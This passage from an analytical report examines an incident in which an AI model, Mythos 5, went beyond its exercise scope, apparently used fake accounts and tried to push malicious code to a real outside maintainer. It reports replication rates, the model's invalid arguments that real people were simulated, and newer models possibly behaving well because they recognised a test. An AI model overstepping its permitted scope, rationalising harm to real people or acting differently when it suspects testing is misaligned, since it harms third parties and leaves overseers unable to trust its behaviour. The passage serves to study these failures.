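These rates are more informative about the recorded run than the unchanged 45 percent was. If the model attacks every time with or without the clarifications, no attack depended on their absence. With only 25 runs at each level, the chance that adding all 16 clarifications would have stopped the attack could still be as high as about 11 percent. On the same figures, an explicit ban had roughly an 88 percent chance of stopping it.

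Before the experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues also removed wording from the model's summary that misleadingly described real people as simulated. The attacks continued without it, so it wasn't needed to keep the attack going. It may still have helped start the attack. The replications don't test this because they begin after the model had chosen its target and written its code.

The probability that a run goes out of scope depends heavily on the point from which it is measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 original runs, or 21 percent. A run like this was unlikely to go out of scope when it began, but by the time the model was about to submit the code, it was almost certain to continue. So most of what made this run one of the nine happened before the point from which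 the Institute restarted it.

Obstacles may partly explain the harmful run. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. Some of the Institute's other exercises contained an error that prohibited the only intended route, and Mythos 5 tried that route in 7 of 10 such runs. To know how much the error contributed, we would need the rate for the same exercises without it.

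Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which earlier attempts at the task had already failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. In the other runs, its reasoning was mainly about practical barriers, such as failing to create an account, rather than harm or scope. Whether the attack looked feasible may therefore often separate attacking runs from harmless ones, and reading the model's reasons for attacking would not reveal this.

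Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the attacks resulted from "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant in 90 percent of its answers, although many human developers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of the invalid arguments favoured continuing the attack. The researchers describe their evidence about what in training caused this as relatively indirect. They also warn that they relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they couldn't verify, and that the results may not apply outside cybersecurity exercises.

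The Institute's results look worse for Mythos 5 than Anthropic's September finding that one plain notice stopped the upload by its original route. The momentum effect may explain the difference. Anthropic put its notice in the output immediately before the model's next action, early in the attack. The Institute put its clarifications in a long summary when the attack was well advanced, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

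### Why newer models attacked less

In both October reports, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. In the Institute's 100 scenarios, the share of runs with an attempted delivery fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while the Institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher test awareness in the newer Anthropic models.

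Anthropic's September study provides some experimental evidence for Anthropic's position. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version developed from the same partly trained model but given more training on respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the final model's reasoning averaged about 4.1 and the other version's 2.8. This is better evidence than a comparison of successive releases, which differ in many ways. But the tests were simulated, so the extra training could have reduced the bias, made the model better at recognising a test, or both.
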